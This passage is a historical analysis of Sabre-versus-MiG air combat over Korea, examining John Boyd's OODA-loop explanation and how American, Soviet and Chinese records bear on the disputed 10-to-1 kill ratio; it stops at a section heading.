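# Korean War Air Combat and the Evidence for John Boyd's Theory of Tempo

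## What was the air war over Korea, and who was John Boyd?

The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 was the first in which jet fighters fought one another. Most of those fights took place over northwestern Korea between the American F-86 Sabre and the Soviet-built MiG-15, swept-wing jets with similar performance. After the armistice, the US Air Force estimated that its Sabre pilots had shot down about ten MiGs for every Sabre they lost. John Boyd, who flew Sabres in the last four months of the war and later became one of the Air Force's most influential and quarrelsome thinkers, came to find that result puzzling. He used his answer to illustrate a general theory of conflict, which held that the side that observes, decides and acts faster wins.

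### Why the jets met over the Yalu

North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, with an air force of secondhand Soviet aircraft. *MiG Alley* (2000), a short official history of the fighter war from the Air Force History and Museums Program, puts the force at about 132 propeller-driven combat aircraft of Second World War types. American pilots, flying for the United Nations command that defended the South, won control of the air in under four weeks. The UN army nearly lost the whole peninsula that summer, but it landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon in September and by late October had come close to the Yalu, the river between North Korea and Chinese Manchuria.

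By then the Soviet Union had moved fighters into northeast China, starting in August with a division of 122 MiG-15s. On November 1 six MiGs dived on a flight of American F-51 Mustangs, propeller fighters from World War II, near the border town of Sinuiju. A week later Lieutenant Russell Brown, in a straight-winged F-80, received credit for shooting down a MiG in the first combat between jets. But the MiG was about 100 miles per hour faster than the F-80, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On November 10 six MiGs shot down a B-29 bomber.

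The fighters met over northwestern Korea because B-29 crews flew there to bomb the Yalu bridges and, later, the airfields that the communist side kept trying to build or repair inside North Korea. MiG pilots took off from Antung, just across the river, to stop them. If they had succeeded, the B-29s could not have operated in the area, and UN troops and supply lines might have come under air attack. So the Air Force shipped a wing of Sabres from the American east coast, and on December 17 Lieutenant Colonel Bruce Hinton led four of them up to the Yalu and scored the first Sabre victory over a MiG. American pilots soon called the area between the Yalu and the Chongchon River to its south "MiG Alley."

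MiG Alley was an awkward place for a Sabre to fight. The main Sabre bases, Kimpo and Suwon, were about 200 miles away, which left fuel for about 20 minutes in the Alley, and less if a fight began. A MiG pilot could wait on the ground at Antung until the Sabres came near, climb on his own side of the river, and choose when to cross. American orders forbade Sabre pilots to chase him back across it, though many did. The National Museum of the USAF's *MiG Alley* explains that the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin told his pilots to stay close to their bases because a captured airman would have proved that the Soviet Union was in the war.

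At first the air fighting rose and fell with the ground war. A Chinese offensive drove the Sabres back to Japan in January 1951, and they resumed operations from Korea in March. On April 12 about 50 MiGs broke into a bomber formation over the Sinuiju bridge. The Americans lost three B-29s, and their air commander, General George Stratemeyer, temporarily halted attacks in that area. By July the armies had settled into trenches near the old border, where they stayed for two years while negotiators argued over a truce, but the jets kept fighting over the Yalu. The Sabres were badly outnumbered. In mid-1951 there were some 445 MiGs across the river against 89 Sabres, only 44 of which were in Korea. At their peak the communist air forces had more than 900 MiGs in the theater, and the Air Force never had more than 150 Sabres there.

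The air war changed again in its last months. Stalin died on March 5, 1953, and by early May the Soviet pilots had left Manchuria. The Air Force counted 56 MiGs destroyed for one Sabre lost between May 8 and 31, and 77 MiGs destroyed in June. The armistice took effect on July 27.

### Who flew the MiGs

Soviet airmen alone flew the new jets' early missions, though American intelligence officers at first supposed that the pilots were Chinese or North Korean. The Soviets wore North Korean uniforms and had orders to speak Korean on the radio, so they carried a pad of phrases spelled out by sound. In combat they went back to Russian, and American listeners heard them. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected after attacking B-29s, came down in UN-held territory, and shot himself to avoid being captured and identified.

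American officials knew that Soviet pilots were fighting over Korea but kept quiet because they feared that an angry public would push them into a wider war with the Soviet Union, possibly a nuclear one. Neither government publicly admitted this until about 40 years later.

Chinese pilots flew their first missions on December 28, 1950, alongside Soviet pilots, and first fought Americans the following month. They were very inexperienced. During two months at Antung they had a serious accident about once every 42 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and their commanders pulled them out for more training, leaving the Soviets to fight alone for the next half year. As the war went on, Chinese and North Korean units took a growing share of the flying, and after the Soviets left they did all of it. The MiGs that Americans fought therefore belonged to three air forces, whose skill differed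 a good deal from one another and from month to month.

### The two aircraft

Soviet designers built the MiG-15 as an interceptor that could climb quickly to the height of enemy bombers and destroy them with a few heavy shells. North American Aviation built the Sabre as a day fighter, to fight other fighters for control of the air.

Both types changed during the war. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Wings & Things Guest Lecture Series*, three versions of the Sabre flew in Korea, and the E began to replace the original A in 1951. The E was easier to maneuver because it had hydraulically powered controls and a tailplane that moved as one piece. The improved MiG-15bis, with a stronger engine, appeared at about the same time. The weights and performance figures below are rounded from those commonly given in reference works; the true values vary with fuel load and engine setting.

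| | F-86E Sabre | MiG-15bis |
|---|---|---|
| Empty weight | about 10,800 lb | about 8,100 lb |
| Engine thrust | about 5,200 lb | about 5,950 lb |
| Climb rate at low level | about 7,300 ft per minute | about 10,000 ft per minute |
| Ceiling | about 47,000 ft | about 51,000 ft |
| Top speed at sea level | about 680 mph | about 670 mph |
| Guns | six .50-caliber machine guns | two 23 mm cannon and one 37 mm cannon |

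The MiG had a stronger engine and a lighter airframe than the Sabre, which gave it about 50 percent more thrust per pound of empty weight and a faster climb. It could also fly higher, so a MiG pilot could often wait above the Sabres and decide whether to attack. American accounts disagree about which aircraft was faster. The Air Force History and Museums Program says it was the Sabre, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says it was the MiG. The difference near the ground was small, and a jet's top speed changes with altitude, so each account may be right for some altitudes.

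Each plane's guns suited its purpose. The Sabre's six machine guns together fired about 120 rounds a second, but the bullets were light, and Hinton used nearly all his ammunition on that first MiG. The MiG's cannon could wreck an aircraft with far fewer hits, but they fired slowly, which made it hard to hit something as quick as a Sabre.

A table like this doesn't show how an aircraft handles. The Sabre was steadier in fast turns and quicker in a dive, while the MiG rolled slowly and could enter a spin from which its pilot did not recover. No Kum-Sok, a North Korean who flew nearly 100 combat missions in the MiG before escaping to the South in 1953, had no doubt that the Sabre was the better fighter. Boyd, who had flown the Sabre, emphasized how much the MiG could do that the Sabre could not. Most writers consider the two about equal.

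### John Boyd

Boyd, the fourth of five children, grew up in Erie, Pennsylvania, during the Depression. His father died when he was three. He enlisted at the end of the Second World War, trained as a gun-turret mechanic, and served in occupied Japan, where he taught athletics and swam competitively. After studying at the University of Iowa, he became an Air Force officer in 1951 and trained on the Sabre. He reached Korea on March 27, 1953.

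As a junior pilot, Boyd flew as a wingman. In the formations of the time, the leader did the shooting and the wingman guarded him from behind. A full tour was 100 missions, and the war ended long before Boyd could complete one. The Super Sabre Society's *40 second boyd* says he flew 22 missions, while other accounts say 29. The higher number is better supported, because Ian Brown's *A New Conception of War* (Marine Corps University Press, 2018) takes it from Boyd's official military records, along with a total of 44 combat flying hours.

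No one credits Boyd with a kill, although some press accounts have wrongly called him an ace, the informal title for a pilot with five or more kills. Sources disagree about whether he ever fired at a MiG. The historian Michael Hankins writes that Boyd never fired his guns in combat, but a HistoryNet profile credits him with damaging a MiG in June 1953. The best story Boyd told about the war was of crossing the Yalu, against orders, with a British exchange pilot. They found a swarm of MiGs, the British pilot's electrical system failed so that he could not shoot, and they spent the whole fight trying not to get shot down.

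Boyd earned his reputation as a pilot after Korea. In 1954 he began teaching at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and he soon joined the Fighter Weapons School there, where the Air Force trained its fighter instructors. He had a standing bet of 40 dollars that he could start a mock fight and be on any opponent's tail within 40 seconds. Admirers say he never had to pay. Hankins notes that detractors question what is so remarkable about an instructor beating his own students with a well-practiced move. Boyd wrote a tactics manual, the *Aerial Attack Study*, which taught pilots to reason through moves and countermoves instead of memorizing a favorite trick.

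He then earned an engineering degree and became an analyst. In the early 1960s, he and a civilian mathematician named Thomas Christie developed energy-maneuverability theory, a way of comparing fighters by how fast each can gain or lose energy. This work took him to the Pentagon in 1966 to help rescue the design of the fighter that became the F-15. He and a few allies, who called themselves the Fighter Mafia, then pushed through a smaller and simpler aircraft, which became the F-16. Boyd thought the Air Force spoiled both planes by making them heavier and more complicated.

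Boyd retired as a colonel in 1975 and spent much of the rest of his life lecturing and taking part in a movement for military reform. His main briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", ran for hours and drew on battles from the ancient world onward. The Marine Corps built its doctrine of maneuver warfare largely on his ideas. He published almost nothing, which has left much room for disagreement about what he meant. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) was the first full volume of his lectures from a university press, and was compiled from recordings and slides. He died in 1997, and officers still disagree sharply about him. General Merrill McPeak, a former head of the Air Force, called him "highly overrated."

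### The ratio and the loop

A kill ratio, which some writers call an exchange ratio, is the number of enemy aircraft destroyed for each friendly aircraft lost, counting only air combat. Here it means MiG-15s destroyed per Sabre lost. Boyd set out to explain a ratio of just over ten to one, based on a count of 792 MiGs and 78 Sabres.

The word "destroyed" can refer to a claim, a credit or a loss. A claim is what a pilot reports having shot down. A credit is a claim his own air force accepts after reviewing evidence such as gun camera film or another pilot's account. A loss is an aircraft that the enemy's own records show as destroyed. Credits can be lower or higher than losses. In November 1950 a Mustang pilot, Major Kendall Carson, hit a MiG and then saw wreckage burning on the ground, but he got no credit because nobody had seen it crash. An air force can also credit a pilot with an aircraft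 that returned to base damaged. The figure of 792 MiGs counts American credits, not losses recorded in Soviet, Chinese or North Korean files.

Boyd's theory rests on a cycle he called the OODA loop, for observation, orientation, decision and action. A pilot sees a glint above him (observation). He works out from training and experience that it is a MiG starting a dive on his leader (orientation), chooses to turn into it (decision), and pulls the stick (action). The MiG pilot responds, and the cycle begins again. If one pilot completes the cycle faster, the other is always reacting to a situation that has already changed, and after a few rounds he becomes confused, then helpless. The historian Martin van Creveld likened the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two his opponent makes. Boyd later drew a far more complicated version, with feedback between the stages, but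 the simple one spread, first among soldiers and then to business consultants and sports coaches.

The air war over Korea seemed to fit this idea well. If the MiG was as good as the Sabre, or in some respects better, its ten-to-one losses needed explaining. The usual explanation was that the Americans had better pilots and equipment. *MIG Operations in Korea*, Taylor's report for the Air War College, credits earlier combat experience, a good gunsight, fast-firing guns and aggressive tactics. Boyd granted that the Americans were better trained but did not think training could account for so wide a margin. As Stephen Robinson recounts in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Boyd concluded that the Sabre let its pilot see more and change maneuver sooner, and so complete the OODA loop faster than the MiG pilot.

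That reasoning assumes a large gap between the two sides' losses in air combat, but the size of the gap is disputed. The Air Force first estimated a kill ratio of 14 to 1 for all its fighters against all enemy aircraft, and its historians later lowered that to 7 to 1. *Air Combat Past, Present and Future* (Stillion and Perdue, 2008) puts the overall ratio for Korea at probably about 2 to 1.

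## How was the 10-to-1 kill ratio produced?

Dividing the 792 MiGs credited to Sabre pilots by the 78 Sabres that the Air Force recorded as lost in air combat gives 10.2. Both numbers came from American files, so they reflect what the Air Force believed it had destroyed and accepted it had lost. Officers had to settle many doubtful cases in both counts, and the rules they followed changed the ratio considerably.

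### From a pilot's report to a credit

Suppose a Sabre pilot fires a long burst at a MiG at 35,000 feet. He sees flashes along the wing and some smoke, and the MiG rolls over and drops away toward the Yalu. Back at Kimpo, he claims that he destroyed it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Korean War Aerial Victory Credits*, the headquarters of Far East Air Forces (the American air command for the war) required proof before crediting a claim, usually a witness's statement, gun-camera film, or a sighting of the wreckage. If headquarters accepted the evidence, it issued a general order confirming the victory.

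Each kind of proof had a weakness. The most likely witness was the wingman, but he was busy guarding his leader's tail. Many MiGs came down in enemy territory, where no American could inspect the wreck. The gun camera ran while the pilot was firing, so the film might show bullets hitting a MiG but not what happened to it afterward. Film did help correct some false claims. HistoryNet describes pilots who came home celebrating a kill, only to see another F-86's markings on their film. In other cases, officers destroyed footage that would have proved their pilots had crossed into China.

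The Air Force doesn't mention a review board in its account of the Korean procedure. It had them in Vietnam, where, according to its *Southeast Asia War (Vietnam War) Aerial Victory Credits*, an airman submitted a written claim within 24 hours, one board processed it within ten days, and a second board of six officers at a higher headquarters confirmed or rejected it.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2023), the Air Force gives a pilot credit for maneuvering an enemy into the ground or forcing him to bail out, as well as for shooting him down, so a MiG that spun into the ground could count even if no bullet had hit it. When two pilots shot down the same MiG, each received half a credit, which kept the total at one as long as both knew they had fired at the same aircraft.

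At first Far East Air Forces also counted aircraft destroyed on the ground, a looser standard than the one American airmen had used in the Second World War. The Air Force has since removed those credits from its list but kept the credits of men from other services who flew its aircraft with its units. In *Air Superiority in Korea*, a lecture at the Air Force's museum, the historian Kenneth Werrell counted at least 51 such exchange pilots in Sabres, with 49 victories among them. If the total of 792 includes all 49, removing them lowers the ratio from 10.2 to 9.5, although a fair calculation would also remove any Sabres those pilots lost.

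The rules for confirming kills were sometimes too strict. Charles Cleveland, who began flying Sabres from Kimpo in 1952, came home one confirmed kill short of becoming an ace. In 2003 a colleague found MiG flight records in Russian archives. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better Late than Never* reports that the Air Force, largely on that evidence, upgraded one of Cleveland's "probables" to a confirmed kill, 55 years late. So the 792 leaves out some MiGs that were destroyed, but it may also include some that got home.

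### From a damaged Sabre to a loss

The 78 Sabre losses used in the ratio may exclude aircraft that were hit by a MiG but crashed later. For example, if a 37 mm shell opened a Sabre's fuel tank near the Yalu, 200 miles from its base, and the engine quit over the Yellow Sea on the way home, the loss might be recorded under another heading. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, lists 14 Sabres lost to battle damage or to running out of fuel after a dogfight, and 12 more lost in combat to unknown causes. Adding these raises the total from 78 to 104 and lowers the ratio to 7.6 to 1.

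Other outcomes are harder to classify. Antiaircraft gunners might shoot down the damaged Sabre on its way south, which would make it a loss to ground fire. The pilot might reach Kimpo and crash on landing, and someone would have to decide whether to record a combat loss or an accident. Or he might land safely and learn that the aircraft was beyond repair. A MiG pilot would then have destroyed the Sabre, but the historian Thomas McKelvey Cleaver, whom Robinson quotes, says that the Air Force did not record an aircraft that returned to base as a combat loss, even if it never flew again. The Air Force did include aircraft written off after landing in a broader tally, which lists 175 Sabres lost to all enemy action, including ground fire.

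Different rules applied to each side's losses. A MiG that crashed during a fight without being hit could count toward the 792 MiG kills, but a Sabre that ran out of fuel because of a fight did not count toward the 78 Sabre losses.

The table below divides the same 792 credits by the different counts of Sabre losses.

| Sabres counted as lost | Number | MiGs credited per Sabre lost |
|---|---|---|
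| Air combat, lowest early count | 58 | 13.7 |
| Air combat, official total | 78 | 10.2 |
| Also battle damage and fuel starvation | 92 | 8.6 |
| Also unknown causes in combat | 104 | 7.6 |
| Enemy action, narrower count | 110 | 7.2 |
| Enemy action, with ground fire and write-offs | 175 | 4.5 |
| All causes, accidents included | 224 | 3.5 |

The bottom rows are too high for an air combat ratio because they include many Sabres that no MiG hit. The top row is too low. A figure of about 100 losses best fits what happened to the pilots. One count lists 120 Sabre pilots who went down, of whom 54 died, 26 returned from captivity and 40 were rescued. Ground fire and operational causes account for 22, which leaves 98. This method misses any Sabre that landed safely but was later scrapped, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Weapons and Warfare gives 138 by assuming one lost aircraft for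 every Sabre pilot killed, captured or missing, but it makes no allowance for ground fire or accidents.

### Where 14, 10, 8 and 7 came from

Journalists were already quoting the ratio during the war, and it kept changing. In one report, Time put it at more than 15 to 1, up from about 8 to 1 over the previous twelve months.

The Air Force's first estimate of 14 to 1 covered all its fighters, but Stillion and Perdue describe 14 to 1 as the highest ratio Western sources gave for Sabres against MiGs. A likely origin for the Sabre version is the early count of 58 losses, since 792 divided by 58 is 13.7.

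Far East Air Forces settled on 10 to 1 in its final report on the war, and the figure is still in official use. *North American F-86 Sabre (Day-Fighter A, E and F Models)*, a page from the Air National Guard's 163d Attack Wing, gives 792 MiGs for 76 Sabres and rounds this to 10 to 1. The last three months of the war helped push the ratio that high, with the Air Force crediting its pilots with 164 victories for four losses. Without those months, the ratio would have been about 8.5 to 1.

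The 8 to 1 figure comes from a higher count of losses. Werrell found that the Air Force admitted losing about 210 Sabres, roughly half of them to enemy action, and concluded that about 100 went down in air combat. He divided about 800 claimed kills by that number. Robinson cites a later figure of 8.2 to 1 from Werrell's book on the Sabre. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *North American F-86A Sabre* now gives "about 8:1" too, but still uses the total of 792 MiGs.

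The Air Force historians' 7-to-1 ratio likewise covers all fighters, not just Sabres. It is easy to confuse with a Sabre ratio because 792 credits divided by 110, the narrower count of Sabres lost to enemy action, is 7.2.

The drop from 10 to 8 therefore came entirely from counting more lost Sabres. The count of 792 MiG kills did not change, though it is much less certain than the count of lost Sabres. An air force knows how many of its own aircraft are missing, however it classifies the causes, but it has to infer how many the enemy lost.

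### The review said to have halved the credits

According to a widely repeated story, the Air Force eventually cut the credits to 379 in a study called Sabre Measures Charlie. The story often includes a kill ratio of 5 to 1, since 379 divided by 78 is 4.9. *Korean Service*, a page on an enthusiast's website called Korean War Online, attributes the figure of 379 to "postwar research" without naming a study or an author.

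In September 1970, the Air Force's Studies and Analysis staff produced a study that, judging by its full title, used air battles from the Second World War and Korea to examine how the relative numbers of aircraft affected each side's losses. That is a different task from reviewing the files to decide which kill credits were sound. At least one historian of the Sabre has used the study's figures for how many aircraft fought but still gives 792 as the number of MiGs claimed.

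The scholarly literature contains no good confirmation that the analysts reviewed the credits and kept 379, though they may have used a lower estimate of MiG losses in some calculations. Robinson surveys the historians who have revised the ratio and does not mention such a review, and Werrell still starts from about 800 credits. The Air Force has never published a list of the 400 or so credits it would have had to remove.

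Korean War Online points out that the American total of 379 is close to the 345 aircraft the Soviets admitted losing. This is weaker support than it looks, because Chinese and North Korean pilots also lost MiGs, so a correct American total ought to be well above the Soviet figure. The 379 figure is best treated as unconfirmed, and an argument about the kill ratio shouldn't rest on it.

### The first months, checked from both sides

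The evidence is better for the first months of Sabre operations, when the Americans fought mainly Soviet pilots and both air forces kept records that historians can now compare. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) checks each side's claims from December 1950 to July 1951 against the other side's recorded losses.

| December 1950 to July 1951 | American Sabre pilots | Soviet MiG pilots |
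|---|---|---|
| Victories claimed | 45 | 37 |
| Losses in the other side's records | 19 | 14 |
| Overclaiming factor | 45 ÷ 19 = 2.37 | 37 ÷ 14 = 2.64 |

The recorded losses are 19 MiGs and 14 Sabres, a ratio of 1.36 to 1. Neither side could have known that at the time. An American officer who trusted his pilots' claims and knew his own losses would have calculated 45 MiGs to 14 Sabres, or more than three to one. A Soviet officer doing the same would have calculated 37 Sabres to 19 MiGs, or nearly two to one in his own side's favor.

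The recorded losses match what at least one American remembered. Captain Dick Becker, who flew Sabres in 1951, said there was no 14-to-1 ratio when he was there and the two sides fought to a draw in the first year.

Overclaiming on this scale was ordinary. Stillion cites American studies from the Second World War which found that fighter crews overestimated their victories by a factor of three and bomber crews by a factor of ten, because many gunners fired at the same attacker and each claimed it. In May 1940, British fighter pilots claimed 499 German aircraft over France, but the Germans lost 299 to the British and French together. By those standards, the Sabre pilots of 1951 were fairly accurate, and slightly more so than the Soviets. In December 1950, Soviet pilots claimed at least eleven Sabres, but the Americans had lost one in air combat.

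The sample is small, covering only 45 credited victories, less than 6 percent of the eventual 792. Two more Sabre losses, perhaps from the "unknown" column, would lower the ratio from 1.36 to 1.19. There is also no strong reason to think the American factor of 2.37 held for the whole war, since the opponents changed, the Americans got better gunsights, and the people judging claims may have become more or less demanding. If it did hold, the 792 credits would correspond to about 334 MiGs destroyed, and the ratio to 78 Sabres would be 4.3.

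### Why honest pilots overclaimed

A pilot who had just fired on a MiG had to start searching the sky again at once, because another MiG might be lining up behind him. Stillion notes that few victors watched their victims all the way to the ground. In a crowded fight, two pilots could also shoot at the same aircraft without seeing each other, and each could sincerely claim the kill.

The Sabre's guns made the problem worse because they could badly damage a MiG without destroying it. Each .50-caliber bullet weighed about 43 grams and carried roughly one gram of incendiary material. The MiG's 23 mm shell weighed 175 grams and held 19 grams of high explosive, and its 37 mm shell weighed 729 grams and held 49 grams. Stillion and Perdue estimate that a 23 mm hit did about six times as much damage as a .50-caliber hit, and a 37 mm hit about 18 times as much. The American bullets were also less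 effective above 35,000 feet, where most of the fighting took place.

The MiG was hard to set on fire or bring down with such bullets. Its fuel tanks sealed themselves when punctured, and it had armor at the rear and a thick bulletproof windscreen. A jet engine could take more damage than the piston engines of the previous war, and its kerosene-based fuel was less likely to ignite than gasoline. By one Air Force estimate, only 6 to 10 percent of the bullets in an attack from behind could destroy a MiG.

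Air Force analysts calculated after the war that a Sabre pilot had to fire an average of 1,024 rounds to shoot down a MiG. That was about 64 percent of his ammunition, or eight and a half seconds of continuous fire from all six guns. Few pilots could have kept a dodging jet in their sights for that long without a break. If the analysts divided by credited kills, which included some MiGs that survived, the true average was higher.

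Yevgeni Pepelyaev, one of the most successful Soviet pilots in Korea, said after the Cold War that MiGs routinely came home with 40 or 50 hits and that the American bullets bounced off "like peas". One MiG crash-landed with more than 200 hits, and mechanics had it flying again eight days later. An American pilot who saw that MiG go down and had film of his bullets hitting it would have had good reason to think he had destroyed it.

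Sabre pilots complained about their machine guns from the start of the war. In early 1953 the Air Force sent over a few Sabres armed with four 20 mm cannon instead, and the evaluators judged the cannon rounds 2.8 times as lethal as the machine-gun rounds. But gas from the cannon made the engines stall on 20 occasions, so nearly all Sabre pilots still had machine guns when the war ended.

### Did the Air Force lower its standards and hide its losses?

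Cleaver thinks honest error explains only part of the inflation. In the passages Robinson quotes, Cleaver argues that the number of MiGs killed became the measure of success for Sabre commanders, much as the body count did for commanders in Vietnam, and that officers relaxed the standard of proof to keep the number rising. By 1952, he writes, they would accept film of a MiG as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen it go down, explode or break up, and its pilot had not ejected. If he is right, the Air Force was counting as kills the kind of damaged MiGs that tended to get home.

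The charge is plausible, but Sabre pilots were already claiming more than two MiGs for every one they destroyed in the first half of 1951, before the date Cleaver gives. To show that falling standards made overclaiming worse, one would need to find a higher overclaiming factor in 1952 and 1953 than in those early months, and then rule out other causes.

Werrell defends the American record, mainly on losses. He says he went through the files and saw "absolutely no evidence" of a conspiracy to conceal Sabre losses. He adds that the Soviets and Chinese claimed about 860 Sabres, some four times as many as the Air Force lost to all causes, so their claims can't be used to show that the Air Force hid losses. He is much less firm about the kill credits. He says pilots' claims have always been a problem, and he doubts that anyone will ever resolve the ones from Korea.

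The Air Force attributed 110 of its 224 lost Sabres to enemy action. The Russian historian Igor Seidov found that number suspiciously low, but one would expect many noncombat losses because early jets crashed often. By August 1953 the Air Force had recorded 643 major accidents with the Sabre, and it blamed 290 of them on failures of material or maintenance.

Cleaver and Werrell disagree less about losses than they seem to. A narrow definition of air combat losses that leaves out scrapped Sabres makes the ratio look better without any conspiracy. Werrell himself estimates about 100 losses, so he already accepts that 78 was too low. The historians Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson argue that air forces tend to award kills with politics and propaganda in mind but have to keep track of their equipment, which is a reason to trust loss records over kill credits in general.

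Undercounted losses can't explain most of the gap between 10 to 1 and a nearly even ratio. Even if MiG pilots had shot down all 224 Sabres the Air Force lost, including those lost in accidents, the 792 credited MiG kills would still give a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Anyone who believes the fight was close to even has to show that hundreds of the MiGs credited as kills made it back to base.

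## What kill ratio do both sides' records support?

Soviet and Chinese records together list about 540 aircraft lost. North Korea has released no figures, but its losses probably bring the total above 600. The Americans lost about 100 Sabres in air combat. Taken at face value, these totals give a ratio of about 6 to 1, well below the official 10 to 1 and well above the nearly even score that some recent writers favor. The ratio is somewhat uncertain because each air force classified its losses differently, and Sabres did not shoot down every MiG on the loss lists.

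### Soviet losses

The best Soviet source is a 1953 internal report by the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps, which commanded the Soviet fighter units in the war. Its commander, General Slyusarev, reported losing 319 aircraft and 110 pilots.

| Period | Aircraft lost | Pilots lost | Enemy aircraft claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1950 to January 1952 | 71 | 34 | 564 |
| 1952 | 172 | 51 | 394 |
| January to July 1953 | 76 | 25 | 139 |
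| Whole war | 319 | 110 | 1,097 |

Slyusarev did not say how the 319 aircraft were lost. Most were probably lost in combat, because he divided his pilots' claims by that number to get a ratio of 3.4 to 1 in the Soviets' favor, which would make little sense if many had crashed in training or on routine flights.

Sabres did not cause all 319 losses, however. Soviet pilots also fought B-29 gunners, F-80s, F-84s and British-built Meteors by day, and the corps counted 107 fights at night, when its opponents were mostly bombers and night fighters. The 319 also include some propeller-driven La-11 fighters, according to *Soviet Pilots of the 64th IAK Killed in Action in Korea*, a page on the history website Nuclear Companion. The number to subtract to get losses to Sabres alone is probably small, since Werrell found that American pilots in other types of aircraft claimed only 45 MiGs, against about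 800 for the Sabre pilots. Weapons and Warfare attributes 309 of the 319 to Sabres but does not name the record it used.

Some writers give higher totals for Soviet losses. Nuclear Companion's *Soviet Korean War Aces* lists 335 aircraft and 120 pilots, and says these figures exclude non-operational losses. Other accounts treat the same 335 as losses from all causes, including accidents. The site also mentions a figure of 345 MiGs from other Soviet sources. The gap between 319 and 345 is about 8 percent, which matters less than the uncertainty about which causes of loss the figures cover.

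Sources conflict on Soviet losses in 1953. Slyusarev reported 76 aircraft lost that year, but Weapons and Warfare's *USAF SABRES VERSUS CHINESE MiGS* gives 47. Perhaps 47 were lost in combat and 29 in other ways, though neither source confirms this. If so, and if the same proportion held for the whole war, Soviet combat losses would fall from 319 to about 197.

Werrell distrusts the loss figures of an air force whose pilots claimed 642 Sabres when the Americans lost only 224 to all causes. He argues that the Soviet and Chinese claims differ so much from American records that they discredit those countries' other figures. But loss records are generally more reliable than claims. Slyusarev was also writing to superiors who had supplied the aircraft and would have to replace them, so if he adjusted the number of losses, he would more likely have lowered it than raised it.

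### Chinese and North Korean losses

The Chinese figure for losses is 224 MiG-15s. Weapons and Warfare attributes it to the Chinese air force's archives and credits all 224 to Sabre pilots. That seems unlikely for an air force of beginners with a high accident rate, unless the Chinese left accidents out of the total.

The available details make a total of this size believable. Between November 1951 and the end of May 1952, seven Chinese divisions with 294 MiGs lost 75 and had another 27 damaged. Mao Zedong was alarmed enough to halt combat missions for a month in June while his officers reviewed what had gone wrong. The Chinese lost another 84 MiGs in 1953, including 27 in combat with Sabres in May, and held a second review. One division lost 48 of its original 60 pilots in a year of combat.

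Subtracting 75 and 84 from 224 leaves 65 MiGs lost in the last seven months of 1952. In those months the Soviets supplied 267 of the improved MiG-15bis, and before the year ended the Chinese asked for 154 more to keep their units at full strength. That is a large request from a force that had lost only 65 aircraft. The Chinese may have been planning for future losses, or they may have lost many more aircraft in accidents than the 224 includes. In the second case, the 224 is mainly a count of combat losses, as Weapons and Warfare assumes.

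Historians have almost no evidence of North Korea's losses. A pilot who defected guessed that the North Koreans lost at least 100 MiGs in combat. Weapons and Warfare lowers this to 75 to allow for exaggeration, without explaining why it chose that number. The pilot would have known his own unit's losses but might have heard about the rest only by rumor, so the true number could easily be 50 or 150. The North Koreans also claimed to have destroyed 5,729 enemy aircraft, so historians will need to check their files carefully if North Korea ever opens them.

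### American losses

The official totals of 78 Sabres lost in air combat, 110 to enemy action and 224 to all causes can be divided into finer categories. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Statistical Digest Fiscal Year 1953* has separate tables for aircraft lost to enemy aircraft, to ground fire, on combat operations but not through enemy action, on operations for unknown reasons, and in accidents on other flights. One table, however, combines losses in air combat with losses to enemy action of unknown cause.

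A Sabre that ran out of fuel after a fight could appear in the table for operations without enemy action, so counting the MiG pilots' real victories requires checking several tables and the individual cases behind them.

The yearbook was secret when the Air Force compiled it, which makes it less likely that its statisticians adjusted the losses to impress the public, although the units in Korea could still have sent them misleading reports. Werrell's estimate of about 100 Sabres lost in air combat remains the best single figure.

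### How historians reached such different ratios

Werrell's ratio of 8.2 to 1 is the highest of the modern estimates because he kept the American credits. He also reports that the Soviets and Chinese admitted losing about 540 aircraft. Dividing that number by the 100 Sabre losses he counts gives 5.4 to 1. He doesn't use their figure because their kill claims were wild, but that is a poor reason to reject the losses they admitted.

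Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson arrived at a kill ratio of 5.835 to 1. Sewell (2013) reports in *F-86 Sabre vs MiG-15 Book Review* that they started from 566 MiGs that the Soviets and Chinese admitted losing and 92 Sabres lost in air combat. Sewell supplied them with many translations from Russian and says he can't be objective about their book. The 566 is close to the sum of the highest Soviet figure, 345, and the Chinese figure, 224. The 92 matches the official 78 plus the 14 Sabres that the Americans lost to battle damage or fuel starvation after a fight.

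Those inputs give a ratio of 6.15 (566 divided by 92), not the published 5.835. Dividing 566 by 97 does give 5.835, so Dildy and Thompson probably used 97 Sabres. The records don't justify three decimal places, since one more lost Sabre would change the ratio to 5.78. They also left out North Korean losses, which would raise the ratio. Their method is still the soundest of those published because it relies mainly on each side's record of its own losses.

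Weapons and Warfare calculates a ratio of 4.4 to 1 by dividing 608 MiG losses (309 Soviet, 224 Chinese and 75 North Korean) by an inflated count of 138 Sabre losses. With 100 Sabre losses, the ratio would be 6.1 to 1.

The lowest estimate is Thomas McKelvey Cleaver's, which is 1.3 to 1.5 in one passage and 1.1 to 1.3 in another. Both times he attributes it to researchers he does not name, as Robinson records in his notes. These figures are all hard to reconcile with the loss records. Even if MiG pilots had shot down all 224 Sabres the Air Force lost, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that the Sabres destroyed only 336 MiGs, about 200 fewer than the Soviets and Chinese admitted losing. If MiG pilots shot down 100 Sabres, the same ratio would mean 150 MiGs destroyed, less than half of the Soviet losses alone.

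Cleaver's view has some support from men who were there. In March 1952 the American ace James Jabara told a Royal Air Force audience that, on average, the Americans lost one jet for every MiG they shot down. But the American jets included the slower F-80s and F-84s, and the Sabre pilots had yet to score most of their victories. Jabara's remark is therefore decent evidence about the first half of the war but little evidence about the final total.

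In his 2021 history, Michael Napier rejects the 10 to 1 ratio but doesn't offer another, because he thinks a ratio of MiGs to Sabres leaves out the other aircraft that the MiG pilots fought. Robinson's survey of the dispute, written at least two years later, cites no newer count from the archives.

### Checking the RAND figure

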